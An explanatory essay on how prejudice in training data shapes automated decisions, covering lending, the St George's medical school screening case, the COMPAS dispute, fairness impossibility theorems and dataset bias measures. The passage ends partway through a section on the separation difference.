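# Detecting Prejudice in Training Data and the Ethics of Automated Decisions

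## How prejudice in data becomes a decision about a person

An automated decision system is software whose score, ranking or classification makes or strongly shapes a decision about a person. Such systems are common in lending and hiring, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) describes their spread into decisions about bail, child protection and welfare. Most of them learn from records of past cases, called training data. In lending, a statistical procedure, rather than a person, works out what makes a good borrower by looking for whatever went along with repayment in the old records. The resulting model applies those patterns to the next applicant.

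Barocas and Selbst (2016) argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that data can pass on the prejudices of earlier decision makers, and can also reflect exclusion and inequality in society at large. Both can happen even if the people who run a system today hold no prejudice themselves. The paper was a reply to advocates of data mining, who argue that it takes human bias out of decisions.

### The path of a loan application

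Suppose a 27-year-old woman applies to refinance her student loans. The lender already has a table of earlier borrowers, with one row per person. Most columns hold features, such as income, debts, years in the current job and the college attended. One column holds the label, which is the recorded outcome the model is trained to predict.

Features are measurements, and they can be less accurate for some people than for others. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of immigrant communities, whose members have historically relied more on informal lending. A credit file that records only bank loans leaves out the informal debts they repaid, so they look like riskier borrowers than they are.

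The lender must choose which outcome to use as the label. If it trains the model to predict which applicants its loan officers approved, the model would reproduce the officers' judgment, including any prejudice in it. Repayment is closer to what the lender wants to know, but it is recorded only for people who received a loan. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows its scale at LendingClub, a US online lender. Of 390,644 applications from 2012, 53,367 led to loans, and 8,644 of those borrowers defaulted. The company rejected the other 337,277 applications, so for 86% of applications nobody knows whether the person would have repaid. If past officers refused good borrowers from one group, the data will not show the mistake. Credit analysts try to fill the gap with estimates, a practice called reject inference, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches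 to Algorithmic Fairness* (Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) discusses. However, the known outcomes all come from people the officers approved.

Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The model then gives the new applicant a score s(v), which estimates P(Y = 1 | V = v), the probability that someone with her features v will repay. The lender picks a threshold c and approves her if s(v) ≥ c. The lender can base c on profit. If a repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $4,500, the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 90%, since 0.9 × 500 = 0.1 × 4,500. This calculation leaves out the harm that a wrongful refusal does to the applicant, which varies with the loan's purpose. Mitchell and colleagues contrast a loan for education with one for a vacation home. A single threshold also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If faulty records lower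 one group's scores by five points, the lender refuses every member whose accurate score would be less than five points above the threshold.

A real case can involve many more steps. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025) announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Earnest denies the allegations, which the office set out in an *Assurance of Discontinuance*. According to that document, until June 2023 "knockout rules" automatically declined applicants who did not have at least a green card, before any assessment of credit. Until September 2017, the score for refinancing loans included the average default rate at the applicant's college, which penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Until 2018 underwriters could in practice override the model on both approval and price, and had no set way of recording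 why. Earnest then designed the model for another product, in part or in whole, to replicate decisions from the refinancing business. If the allegations are right, underwriters' discretionary decisions became training data for a later model.

### Wrong records, and accurate records of an unequal world

The remedy depends on the kind of bias, although people often call all of these problems "biased data". Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, where the data are representative and accurate but the world they record is unjust.

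Historical inequality is a form of societal bias. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) links credit files, census records and tax returns for more than 25 million people. In 2020 the average credit score was 719 for White individuals and 621 for Black individuals. By age 30, 73% of Black individuals had a payment at least 90 days overdue on their credit report, compared with 36% of White individuals, and the most common source was unpaid phone, television and utility bills. Differences in income and wealth explained at most 10 to 35% of such gaps between groups. Childhood surroundings explained more than half of the differences between hometowns, even though scoring formulas are not allowed to use race, income or location. To the extent that these files are correct, a model trained on them learns accurate patterns, but it still counts childhood disadvantages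 against adults who apply for loans.

Label bias is systematic error in recorded outcomes that disadvantages one group. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) illustrates it with a loan officer who rejects applicants because of their ethnicity. The file records "reject" where a fair decision would have been "approve", and the model is trained only on what the file records. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) varies the amount of this error in a lending example. The more the recorded labels differed from the true ones, the less accurate the model became, and most of the corrections that adjust a model's output after training failed to meet any of the group fairness measures.

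A group is underrepresented when its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the people the system will assess. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, mention data from smartphone apps, which can miss older and poorer people because fewer of them own a smartphone. The model then has few examples of them to learn from, so its predictions for them are less reliable. In US credit files the problem is probably smaller than many suppose. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, found that only 2.7% of adults had no credit record in December 2020, though another 9.8% had a record too thin or too old to score. They also cut a widely cited estimate for 2010 roughly in half. Bakker and colleagues found that the share of people with a credit file by age 30,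 about 91%, differs little by race; the racial gap is mostly in what the files contain.

A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, from which someone can guess a protected attribute. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the name on a résumé as an example of a single feature and a person's browsing history as an example of a combination. Deleting the column for race or sex does little because the other columns still carry the information.

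The right remedy depends on which of these problems a dataset has. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector fails too often on women. She adds photographs of women, and it improves. Her colleague is building a model to pick job candidates, trained on human assessors' ratings. It rates women as unsuitable far more often than men, so he too collects more records of women. The model doesn't improve, because the new records contain the same slanted ratings.

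Accurate records pose a harder problem because there is no error to correct. US credit reports drop bankruptcies after seven or ten years, depending on the type, even though the records are accurate and may well predict default. The rule depends on a judgment about how long a past failure should count against a person, which cannot be derived from data.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

One of the earliest and clearest known cases began in the 1970s, when Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, grew tired of how long applications took to read and started writing a program to screen them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how the school's assessors, himself included, made their choices, and designed the program to imitate them. He hoped to make screening more consistent as well as faster. The screening mattered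 a great deal because about three-quarters of applicants never reached an interview, and about 70% of those who did received an offer. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside its human assessors, and the two agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

The application form had no question about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian", and penalized the second group. Higher scores counted against applicants. A non-European name could add 15 points, and being a woman added 3 on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered this in November 1986 when he walked past an office where an administrator was processing forms. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls asking the administrator to enter one applicant as a white man, which gave a score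 of 19 and an interview, and then as a non-white woman, which gave 37 and a rejection. The difference of 18 equals the sum of the two penalties. The administrator had raised the matter two years earlier, and his manager had told him to keep it confidential.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, informed the Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to a government answer in Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988). Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in the *British Medical Journal* editorial *A Blot on the Profession*, reported that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Three rejected applicants later received offers.

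The editorial stressed that the program reflected existing bias and added none. Its 90 to 95% agreement with the selectors had persuaded the school to trust it, but this figure measured how well the program copied their decisions, including the prejudiced ones. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) makes the general point that a model trained on tainted examples will look accurate on standard tests, because those tests use the same tainted examples as the right answers.

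St George's was probably not the worst offender. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, but its selectors' habits were recorded as numbers that an investigator could read. A later national study, *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and other predictors, it found applicants from ethnic minorities 1.46 times less likely to gain a place, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.74. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to names much as Franglen's program had. Modern models seldom contain evidence as plain as a 15-point penalty, because the effect of a surname may be spread over thousands of numbers that mean nothing individually.

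### Measuring fairness

When researchers can't detect prejudice by reading the code, they compare results between groups. The table shows two hypothetical groups of 100 loan applicants each. The groups differ in base rate, which is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. In this case, 60% of group A would repay, compared with 40% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
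| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved | 50 | 30 |
| Approved and would repay | 45 | 24 |
| **Demographic parity:** approved, out of all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% |
| **Equal opportunity:** approved, out of those who would repay | 45/60 = 75% | 24/40 = 60% |
| **Predictive parity:** would repay, out of those approved | 45/50 = 90% | 24/30 = 80% |
| **False positive rate:** approved, out of those who would not repay | 5/40 = 12.5% | 6/60 = 10% |

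Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, regardless of what the applicants would go on to do. In lending, equal opportunity requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. Predictive parity requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system wrongly predicts will have it. When a lender predicts repayment, a false positive is a loan approved for someone who will not repay it. When a court deciding bail predicts a new arrest, a false positive is a "high risk" label on someone who would not have been arrested again. A high false positive rate therefore harms defendants but may please loan applicants.

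The lender in the table meets none of the four standards, and its failures suggest both harshness and leniency towards group B. A creditworthy member of group B faces a 40% chance of refusal, against 25% in group A, which looks harsh. Yet 20% of loans to group B go bad, against 10% in group A, and the lender could cite that as proof of leniency. Real credit scores show the same conflict. Bakker and colleagues found that among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black individuals fell seriously behind on a payment in the next four years, against 47% of White individuals, so the score understated the gap in repayment. When they compared people with the same later repayment record, they still found a gap in scores. Some of these conflicts are mathematically unavoidable when base rates differ.

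An actual lender could not fill in the whole table. It would know whom it approved and who among them repaid, which is enough to measure demographic parity and predictive parity. It could not measure equal opportunity, because it would not know how many rejected applicants would have repaid (here, 15 in group A and 16 in group B).

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact, which are close to what European law calls direct and indirect discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, whether a rule uses the attribute openly or someone acts with intent. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule falls harder on one group without adequate justification, and it requires no intent. The St George's program, which had a category for "non-Caucasian",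 is a clear instance of disparate treatment, while the college default rate in the Earnest case is an alleged instance of disparate impact. Edwin Eboigbe, in an abstract on the Legal Theory Blog (2026), places a discriminatory rule that someone wrote into the code under disparate treatment and a pattern absorbed from skewed training data under disparate impact. St George's fits both descriptions, since Franglen wrote the rule himself and took it from past decisions. How much legal force disparate impact still has in the United States is in dispute, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) considers the federal employment agency's reading of it unconstitutional.

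The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb for spotting possible disparate impact. It comes from hiring, but the arithmetic works for any selection. A group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In the table, group B's rate is 30% and group A's is 50%, which gives a ratio of 60%. Group B would need 40 approvals to pass. However, the rule does not account for merit. A lender with perfect foresight, who approved exactly the people who would repay, would approve 60 from group A and 40 from group B. The ratio would be 67%, still below the threshold. Whether the lender has done anything wrong then depends on its justification and on whether the records behind the figures of 60 and 40 are correct.

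### The ethical questions

Even with perfect records, it would still be unclear which measure of fairness the lender owes the 27-year-old woman if the measures disagree, and who should choose. It would also be unclear whether the lender may ask her race to check whether its model harms people like her. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone describes the paradox that a decision maker must ignore protected attributes to avoid disparate treatment but consider them to avoid disparate impact. The Commission for Racial Equality met the same problem at St George's and recommended that the application form ask about racial origin.

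If an applicant is refused a loan because of a faulty record, is the lender responsible, or the company that built the model, or the underwriter who could have overridden the score? If the record is accurate but reflects past injustice, should the lender or the applicant bear the cost of correcting it? And if the record is accurate and the prediction is sound, is it fair to refuse her because similar borrowers did not repay?

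## What mathematical proofs show about fairness and hidden label bias

The lender in the earlier example looked harsh towards one group by some measures and lenient by others. In 2016, the same conflict led to a public argument over a risk score that American courts use. Researchers soon proved that no imperfect score could have satisfied both sides. But their proofs assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, and simple arithmetic shows that nobody can check this from the records alone.

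### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is commercial software that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, is now called Equivant. Defendants answer a questionnaire that covers past arrests, housing and work, among other things, but not race. The software then scores each defendant from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

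In May 2016 ProPublica, a US investigative news organization, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. It obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, matched them to court and jail records, and looked for new arrests within two years. The table below uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. A "flag" is a medium or high score, which ProPublica treated as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

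| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| **Base rate:** reoffended, out of all defendants | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| **False positive rate:** flagged, out of those who did not reoffend | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| **False negative rate:** not flagged, out of those who reoffended | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| **Positive predictive value:** reoffended, out of those flagged | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

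ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been flagged, while White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones not to have been flagged. Northpointe answered that the score had predictive parity. A flag was right about 60% of the time for both groups, so a judge could read it the same way whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica replied that this was the view of the product's customers, mainly judges, and that things look very different to defendants whom the score wrongly marks as future criminals.

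Later analyses also found the gap in error rates that ProPublica reported. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for a flag too low, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that a large gap remained at the higher cutoff they preferred. When she compared defendants of the same age and sex, with similar records and charges, the odds of a flag among those who did not reoffend were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants, down from 2.6 times without the adjustment. A fault in ProPublica's dataset inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that it barely affected the error rates.

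### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates follows from Northpointe's own standard. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. In a group of N people, pN will reoffend, and the score flags a share 1 − FNR of them. That gives p(1 − FNR)N correct flags. The other (1 − p)N people will not reoffend, and the score flags a share FPR of them, which gives (1 − p)FPR × N wrong flags. Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

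(1 − p)FPR / [p(1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and, after rearranging,

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The formula holds however people are flagged, because it depends only on counts of people. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only p/(1 − p) can still differ, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The next table shows the result for two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40%.

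| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (60% of those who will reoffend) | 300 | 180 |
| All flags (60% of them correct) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| **False positive rate** | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

Someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the group with the 50% base rate as in the other group. Equalizing the false positive rates requires either changing the false negative rates or giving up predictive parity. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept predictive parity and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for White defendants, it would miss about 70% of Black defendants who reoffend, instead of 28%. Without predictive parity, both groups in the table could have a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative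 rate of 40%, but a flag would be right 78% of the time in the group with the higher base rate and 60% of the time in the other. Chouldechova thought giving up predictive parity was better in some cases, perhaps with different cutoffs for the two groups. Even a small departure from predictive parity leaves much more room to adjust the error rates, so the choice in practice is not all-or-nothing.

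She also calculated how unequal error rates could affect defendants under a simple rule in which a flag adds a year to a sentence. Using ProPublica's rates, she found that among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average 0.21 years, or about 11 weeks, more than White defendants.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

A court might hope to avoid the problem by dropping the cutoff and giving judges a probability instead. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't help. They considered three conditions:

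- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

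The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people who will reoffend and x the average score of people who will not. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who will reoffend, so the group's average score equals its base rate p:

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 30%, x must equal both 1 − y and 3/7 of 1 − y, which is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0. Prediction must then be perfect, with a score of 100% for everyone who will reoffend and zero for everyone else. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and other solutions exist. One is to give everybody the base rate as their score, but that score would be useless for telling people apart.

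Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to human risk estimates too, such as those of a judge who works without software.

### What unequal error rates show

Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend any of the three conditions over the others. Their theorem presents a moral dilemma only if fairness requires all three, and several writers deny that it does.

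In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argued that accurate scores can be expected to produce unequal error rates whenever risk differs between groups. Suppose, for example, that everyone has either a 60% or a 20% risk of reoffending, the scores are exactly right, and a court flags anyone above 50%. In the first group of 1,000 people, 750 have the higher risk, and 50% of the group will reoffend. The court flags 300 of the 500 who will not, a false positive rate of 60%. In the second group of 1,000, only 250 have the higher risk, and 30% of the group will reoffend. The court flags 100 of the 700 who will not, a false positive rate of 14%. Yet the court has treated people with the same risk alike. To close the gap, it would have to clear some people with a 60% risk in the first group or flag some with a 20% risk in the second. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn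 that such adjustments can harm members of both groups. They generally favor treating people of similar risk alike, but they allow exceptions, such as different lending standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) imagined people who are each given a random coin and then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Every coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no method could predict better. Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair.

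Now suppose that room A has 12 people with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance, while room B has 10 people at 60% and 10 at 40%. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, each room has 10 heads among its 20 people, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. A prediction of heads is right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria that people have proposed as requirements of fairness, and this algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups. It violates predictive parity as well as the error rate criteria, so the example counts against both Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's.

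Hedden needs only one fair algorithm that violates a criterion to show that fairness does not require it. But the rooms in his coin example have no history of oppression and do not affect how the coins land, whereas race can affect the circumstances that a risk score measures. Hedden acknowledges this difference and accepts that a violation may still be evidence of unfairness. According to a reply to Hedden, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, his argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and some of the criteria might even be necessary for fairness in some of them. The coin example alone cannot settle whether this is right, because Hedden designed it to exclude the social facts in dispute.

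In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error rates as evidence. She argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but hold him liable in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction is a much worse mistake than a wrongful award of damages. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positive to false negative rates between groups, which appears to show how a system weighs the two kinds of mistake. On ProPublica's figures, the ratio for COMPAS is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for White defendants. It looks as though COMPAS gives more weight to avoiding missed reoffenders among Black defendants and to avoiding wrongful flags among White defendants.

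Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading, since base rates alone can shift the ratio. In the worked table above, it is 1.0 for one group and 0.43 for the other, although the flags are equally reliable. She treats a gap as a reason to investigate whether the data are wrong, as when arrests reflect policing as well as crime, or whether a system using accurate data compounds an earlier injustice. Her example of the latter is a parole board that counts childhood abuse against a prisoner because victims of abuse reoffend more often. Her claim is more modest than ProPublica's charge of bias, and it fits the mathematics better.

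### The limits of calibration

Calibration alone does not make a score fair, as Corbett-Davies and Goel show. Suppose 80% of the people in a neighbourhood repay their loans, among Black and White residents alike, and a bank gives every resident a score of 80%. The scores are calibrated. If the bank lends only to people who score above 90%, it refuses the whole neighbourhood, including residents whose income and credit history would have given them a score of 95%. A bank that wanted to exclude a minority could do so by ignoring individuals' incomes and credit histories in the areas where most of that minority live. This closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

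Calibration can also require a system to use a protected attribute. In Broward County, 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. The rating therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's, which is why Corbett-Davies and Goel support scores that take account of sex. Northpointe sells a separate version of COMPAS for women, but the county did not use it. When a system can be calibrated only by using group membership, Hedden would sooner give up the rule against using it than give up calibration.

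Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, questions whether fairness requires calibration. He argues that people do not consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. In a related example from Hellman, an exam measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's because some men who know little still get good grades. The grades mean different things for men and women, but it would be odd to say that the exam treats men as a group unfairly. Hellman argues that fairness depends on the direction of the errors.

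### Ways around the theorem

Some replies weaken the conditions. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a condition called Spanning, which every calibrated score meets. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equal false positive and false negative rates outside trivial cases. However, a score that meets Spanning need not be calibrated, so the same value may correspond to different risks in different groups.

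In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most of these measures define bias as a departure from profit maximization and so reflect the decision maker's interests. He argues that the apparent contradictions disappear when profits are maximized. However, a lender with accurate scores and a single profitable cutoff can still have unequal error rates. Kasy proposes studying how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between and within groups. Such a study could include the harm of a refused loan, which none of the measures in the tables includes.

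In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) argues that the theorem seems to pose a dilemma only because researchers consider a single decision and treat everything around it as fixed. The exception for perfect prediction illustrates the problem. A perfect score would meet all of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions but, like the lender with perfect foresight, would still select the two groups at different rates. If a court jailed everyone the score flagged, it would jail a larger share of the group with the higher base rate. If discrimination had produced that higher rate, the court would be punishing the group for the effects of discrimination against it.

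Green suggests that governments reduce both the inequalities that make base rates differ and the harm people suffer from an unfavourable decision. In college admissions, this would mean better schooling for disadvantaged children and more ways to make a good living without a degree. For defendants, it would mean alternatives to jail before trial. Chouldechova's analysis also suggests that the consequences of a decision matter, because it applies only where a high score brings a stricter penalty. Some courts use risk scores to direct people towards help, and a false positive then harms the defendant much less.

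These reforms would shrink the problem, but most of them would take years. Meanwhile, judges must choose a cutoff, and the identity will hold for it as long as base rates differ. Official guidance is of limited use here because, as Bambauer and Zarsky find in *Fair-Enough AI*, policy documents on AI offer few concrete standards and little help in choosing between competing kinds of unfairness.

### Why label bias is hidden

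All of these arguments depend on base rates, which researchers calculate from labels. If the labels are wrong, the gap between two groups may be smaller than it looks, or may not exist. Green believes that past and present discrimination puts Black Americans at a higher risk of committing crimes, apart from any bias in arrests. Hellman puts more weight on the possibility that the arrest data are wrong. The theorem can't be used to settle this disagreement, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume a set of outcomes, wherever it came from.

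We can't settle the question from the records either. Suppose a company's files on 1,000 employees from one group list 300 as successes and 700 as failures. Two different histories could have produced these files.

| | Biased labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who truly succeeded | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) |
| Successes that supervisors recorded as failures | 100 | 0 |
| Recorded successes | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
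| Recorded failures | 700 | 700 |

In one history, supervisors recorded a quarter of the successes as failures, while in the other they recorded every outcome correctly. The files can be identical in both, down to each employee's age, education and job title. A statistical test is calculated from the files alone, so it must give the same result in both. A larger dataset would give a more precise estimate of the recorded rate of 30%, but not of the true rate. The same reasoning applies to any biased dataset, because there is always a possible history in which every label in it is correct.

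Let q be the true success rate and m the share of successes that supervisors record as failures. If they never record a failure as a success, the recorded success rate is r = q(1 − m). r can be calculated from the files, but this one equation cannot determine both q and m. If r is 30%, q could be 30%, 40% or 60%, depending on whether m is 0%, 25% or 50%.

Fairness measures calculated from the files can't detect biased labels, just as the accuracy figure at St George's couldn't. A model that copied the biased labels in the table would make no errors when scored against them, but it would reject 100 of the 400 people who would have succeeded. The table could also include a second group whose true and recorded success rates are both 40%. If the first group's labels are biased, the two groups have equal base rates and Kleinberg and colleagues' exception applies, but if the labels are correct,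 the base rates differ and the conflict is real. Nobody can tell from the files which is the case.

The records behind the COMPAS dispute have this weakness because they show arrests, not offences. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the national statistics she used. She warns that tests of fairness may mislead if police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another. The base rates in ProPublica's data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. The same rates would result if 65% of both groups had reoffended and police had arrested 78% of the Black reoffenders and 60% of the White ones. This case is hypothetical, and the figures are not evidence that it happened, but the arrest records cannot rule it out.

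To choose between explanations that fit the data equally well, an investigator has to assume something about how often the labels are wrong in each group, or about the true base rates. Suppose the files show success rates of 40% and 30% in two groups, and supervisors' only mistakes are missed successes. If the investigator assumes that supervisors miss the same proportion of successes in both groups, the gap is real and the true rates also have a ratio of 4 to 3. If the investigator instead assumes that the groups truly succeed equally often and that the labels in the higher group are correct, the whole gap is label bias and supervisors missed a quarter of the successes in the lower group.

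Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution to label bias in criminal justice. Practitioners often train models on arrests for violent crime because they believe these are less biased than arrests for minor offences. That assumption about the labels has to be supported by evidence from outside the arrest records.

An employer may be able to test the labels directly by having someone else assess the work of a random sample of people recorded as failures. If supervisors had missed a quarter of the successes in the example, a sample of 70 would contain about 10 people who had succeeded. If the labels were correct, it would contain none. The test works only if the new assessors do not share the supervisors' prejudice.

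## Measuring bias in tables of records

Reassessing old cases is slow and expensive, so investigators usually begin with measures they can calculate from existing records. These measures compare how many records each group has, how often each group has the favourable label, and how well the other columns predict group membership. They can't prove that labels are wrong, because a biased file and a correct one can contain identical records. But they cost almost nothing to calculate, and some predict fairly well what a model will do with the data.

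The usual example is Adult, a table of records on 48,842 people from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. Researchers use it to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and treat a prediction of high income as the favourable outcome. In the data that Ceccon and colleagues describe, 68% of the people are men, and 31.3% of the men have a high income, compared with 11.4% of the women.

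### Group shares and label rates

The simplest measure is the difference between the groups' shares of the data, which Ceccon and colleagues call the representation difference:

RD = P(man) − P(woman) = 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36

A value of zero means equal numbers of men and women. Whether 0.36 means that women are underrepresented depends on the people the system will assess. If a third of loan applicants are women, a table that is 32% women is about right.

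Investigators also compare how often each group has the favourable label, either as a difference or as a ratio:

difference = 31.3% − 11.4% = 19.9 percentage points

ratio = 11.4 / 31.3 = 0.36

*DispaRisk* (2024), a paper on auditing datasets, uses differences in shares and in label rates as the baseline for its own method. The ratio can be compared with the four-fifths rule, and 0.36 is far below the rule's threshold of 0.8. The difference and the ratio can give different impressions. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by one point but have a ratio of 0.5, while rates of 90% and 80% differ by ten points and pass the four-fifths rule.

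A gap of 20 points doesn't show label bias, even though it looks like strong evidence of prejudice. For wrong records to explain the whole gap, the survey would have to have missed 64% of the women who earned more than $50,000 and none of the men. That is hard to believe when people reported their own incomes, even though *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a review of the field's data, notes that households tend to under-report them. It is more likely that far fewer women than men earned that much in 1994. Discrimination in pay and promotion may be part of the reason, but then the label correctly records an unfair situation. The same gap in supervisors' ratings would be more suspicious, because a prejudiced supervisor can just give a low rating.

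### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

To measure proxies, an investigator trains a second model to guess the protected attribute from all the other columns. The usual score for such a model is the AUC, or "area under the curve", which has a simple meaning. Pick one man and one woman at random from the table and let the model give each a score h for how likely that person is to be a man. The AUC is the probability that the man gets the higher score:

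AUC = P(h(man) > h(woman))

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect guessing gives 1. Always predicting the larger group can raise a model's accuracy but not its AUC. A model that predicted that everyone in the Adult dataset was a man would be right 68% of the time, but its AUC would be 0.5.

For sex in Adult, the AUC is 0.93. With the sex column deleted, a model can still use the other columns to put 93 out of 100 such pairs in the right order. One of those columns gives each person's place in the household, with entries such as "husband" and "wife".

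Deleting more columns helps only slowly. *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a shorter paper by Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, removed the columns of Adult one at a time, always taking the one most closely related to sex. The AUC for predicting sex from the remaining columns fell from 0.93 with 13 columns to 0.87 with 12, 0.78 with 7 and 0.57 with 6. Sex became hard to guess only after more than half of the columns were deleted, and some of those columns would also have helped to predict income.

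A high AUC shows that a model could treat men and women differently without a column for sex. Whether it does depends on the labels. If the labels are less favorable to women, the model can use strong proxies for sex to score women lower.

### A warning sign for label bias

Ceccon and colleagues also propose a measure that is supposed to signal label bias, called the separation difference. It starts from a model that predicts the label, such as high income. Take one person who has the favourable label and one who does not. The model ranks the pair correctly if the first person gets the higher score. The separation difference compares how often this happens in four kinds of pair:

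within-group difference = P(correct for two men) − P(correct for two women)

cross-group difference = P(correct for a high-earning man and a low-earning woman) − P(correct for a high-earning woman and a low-earning man)

separation difference = average of the two

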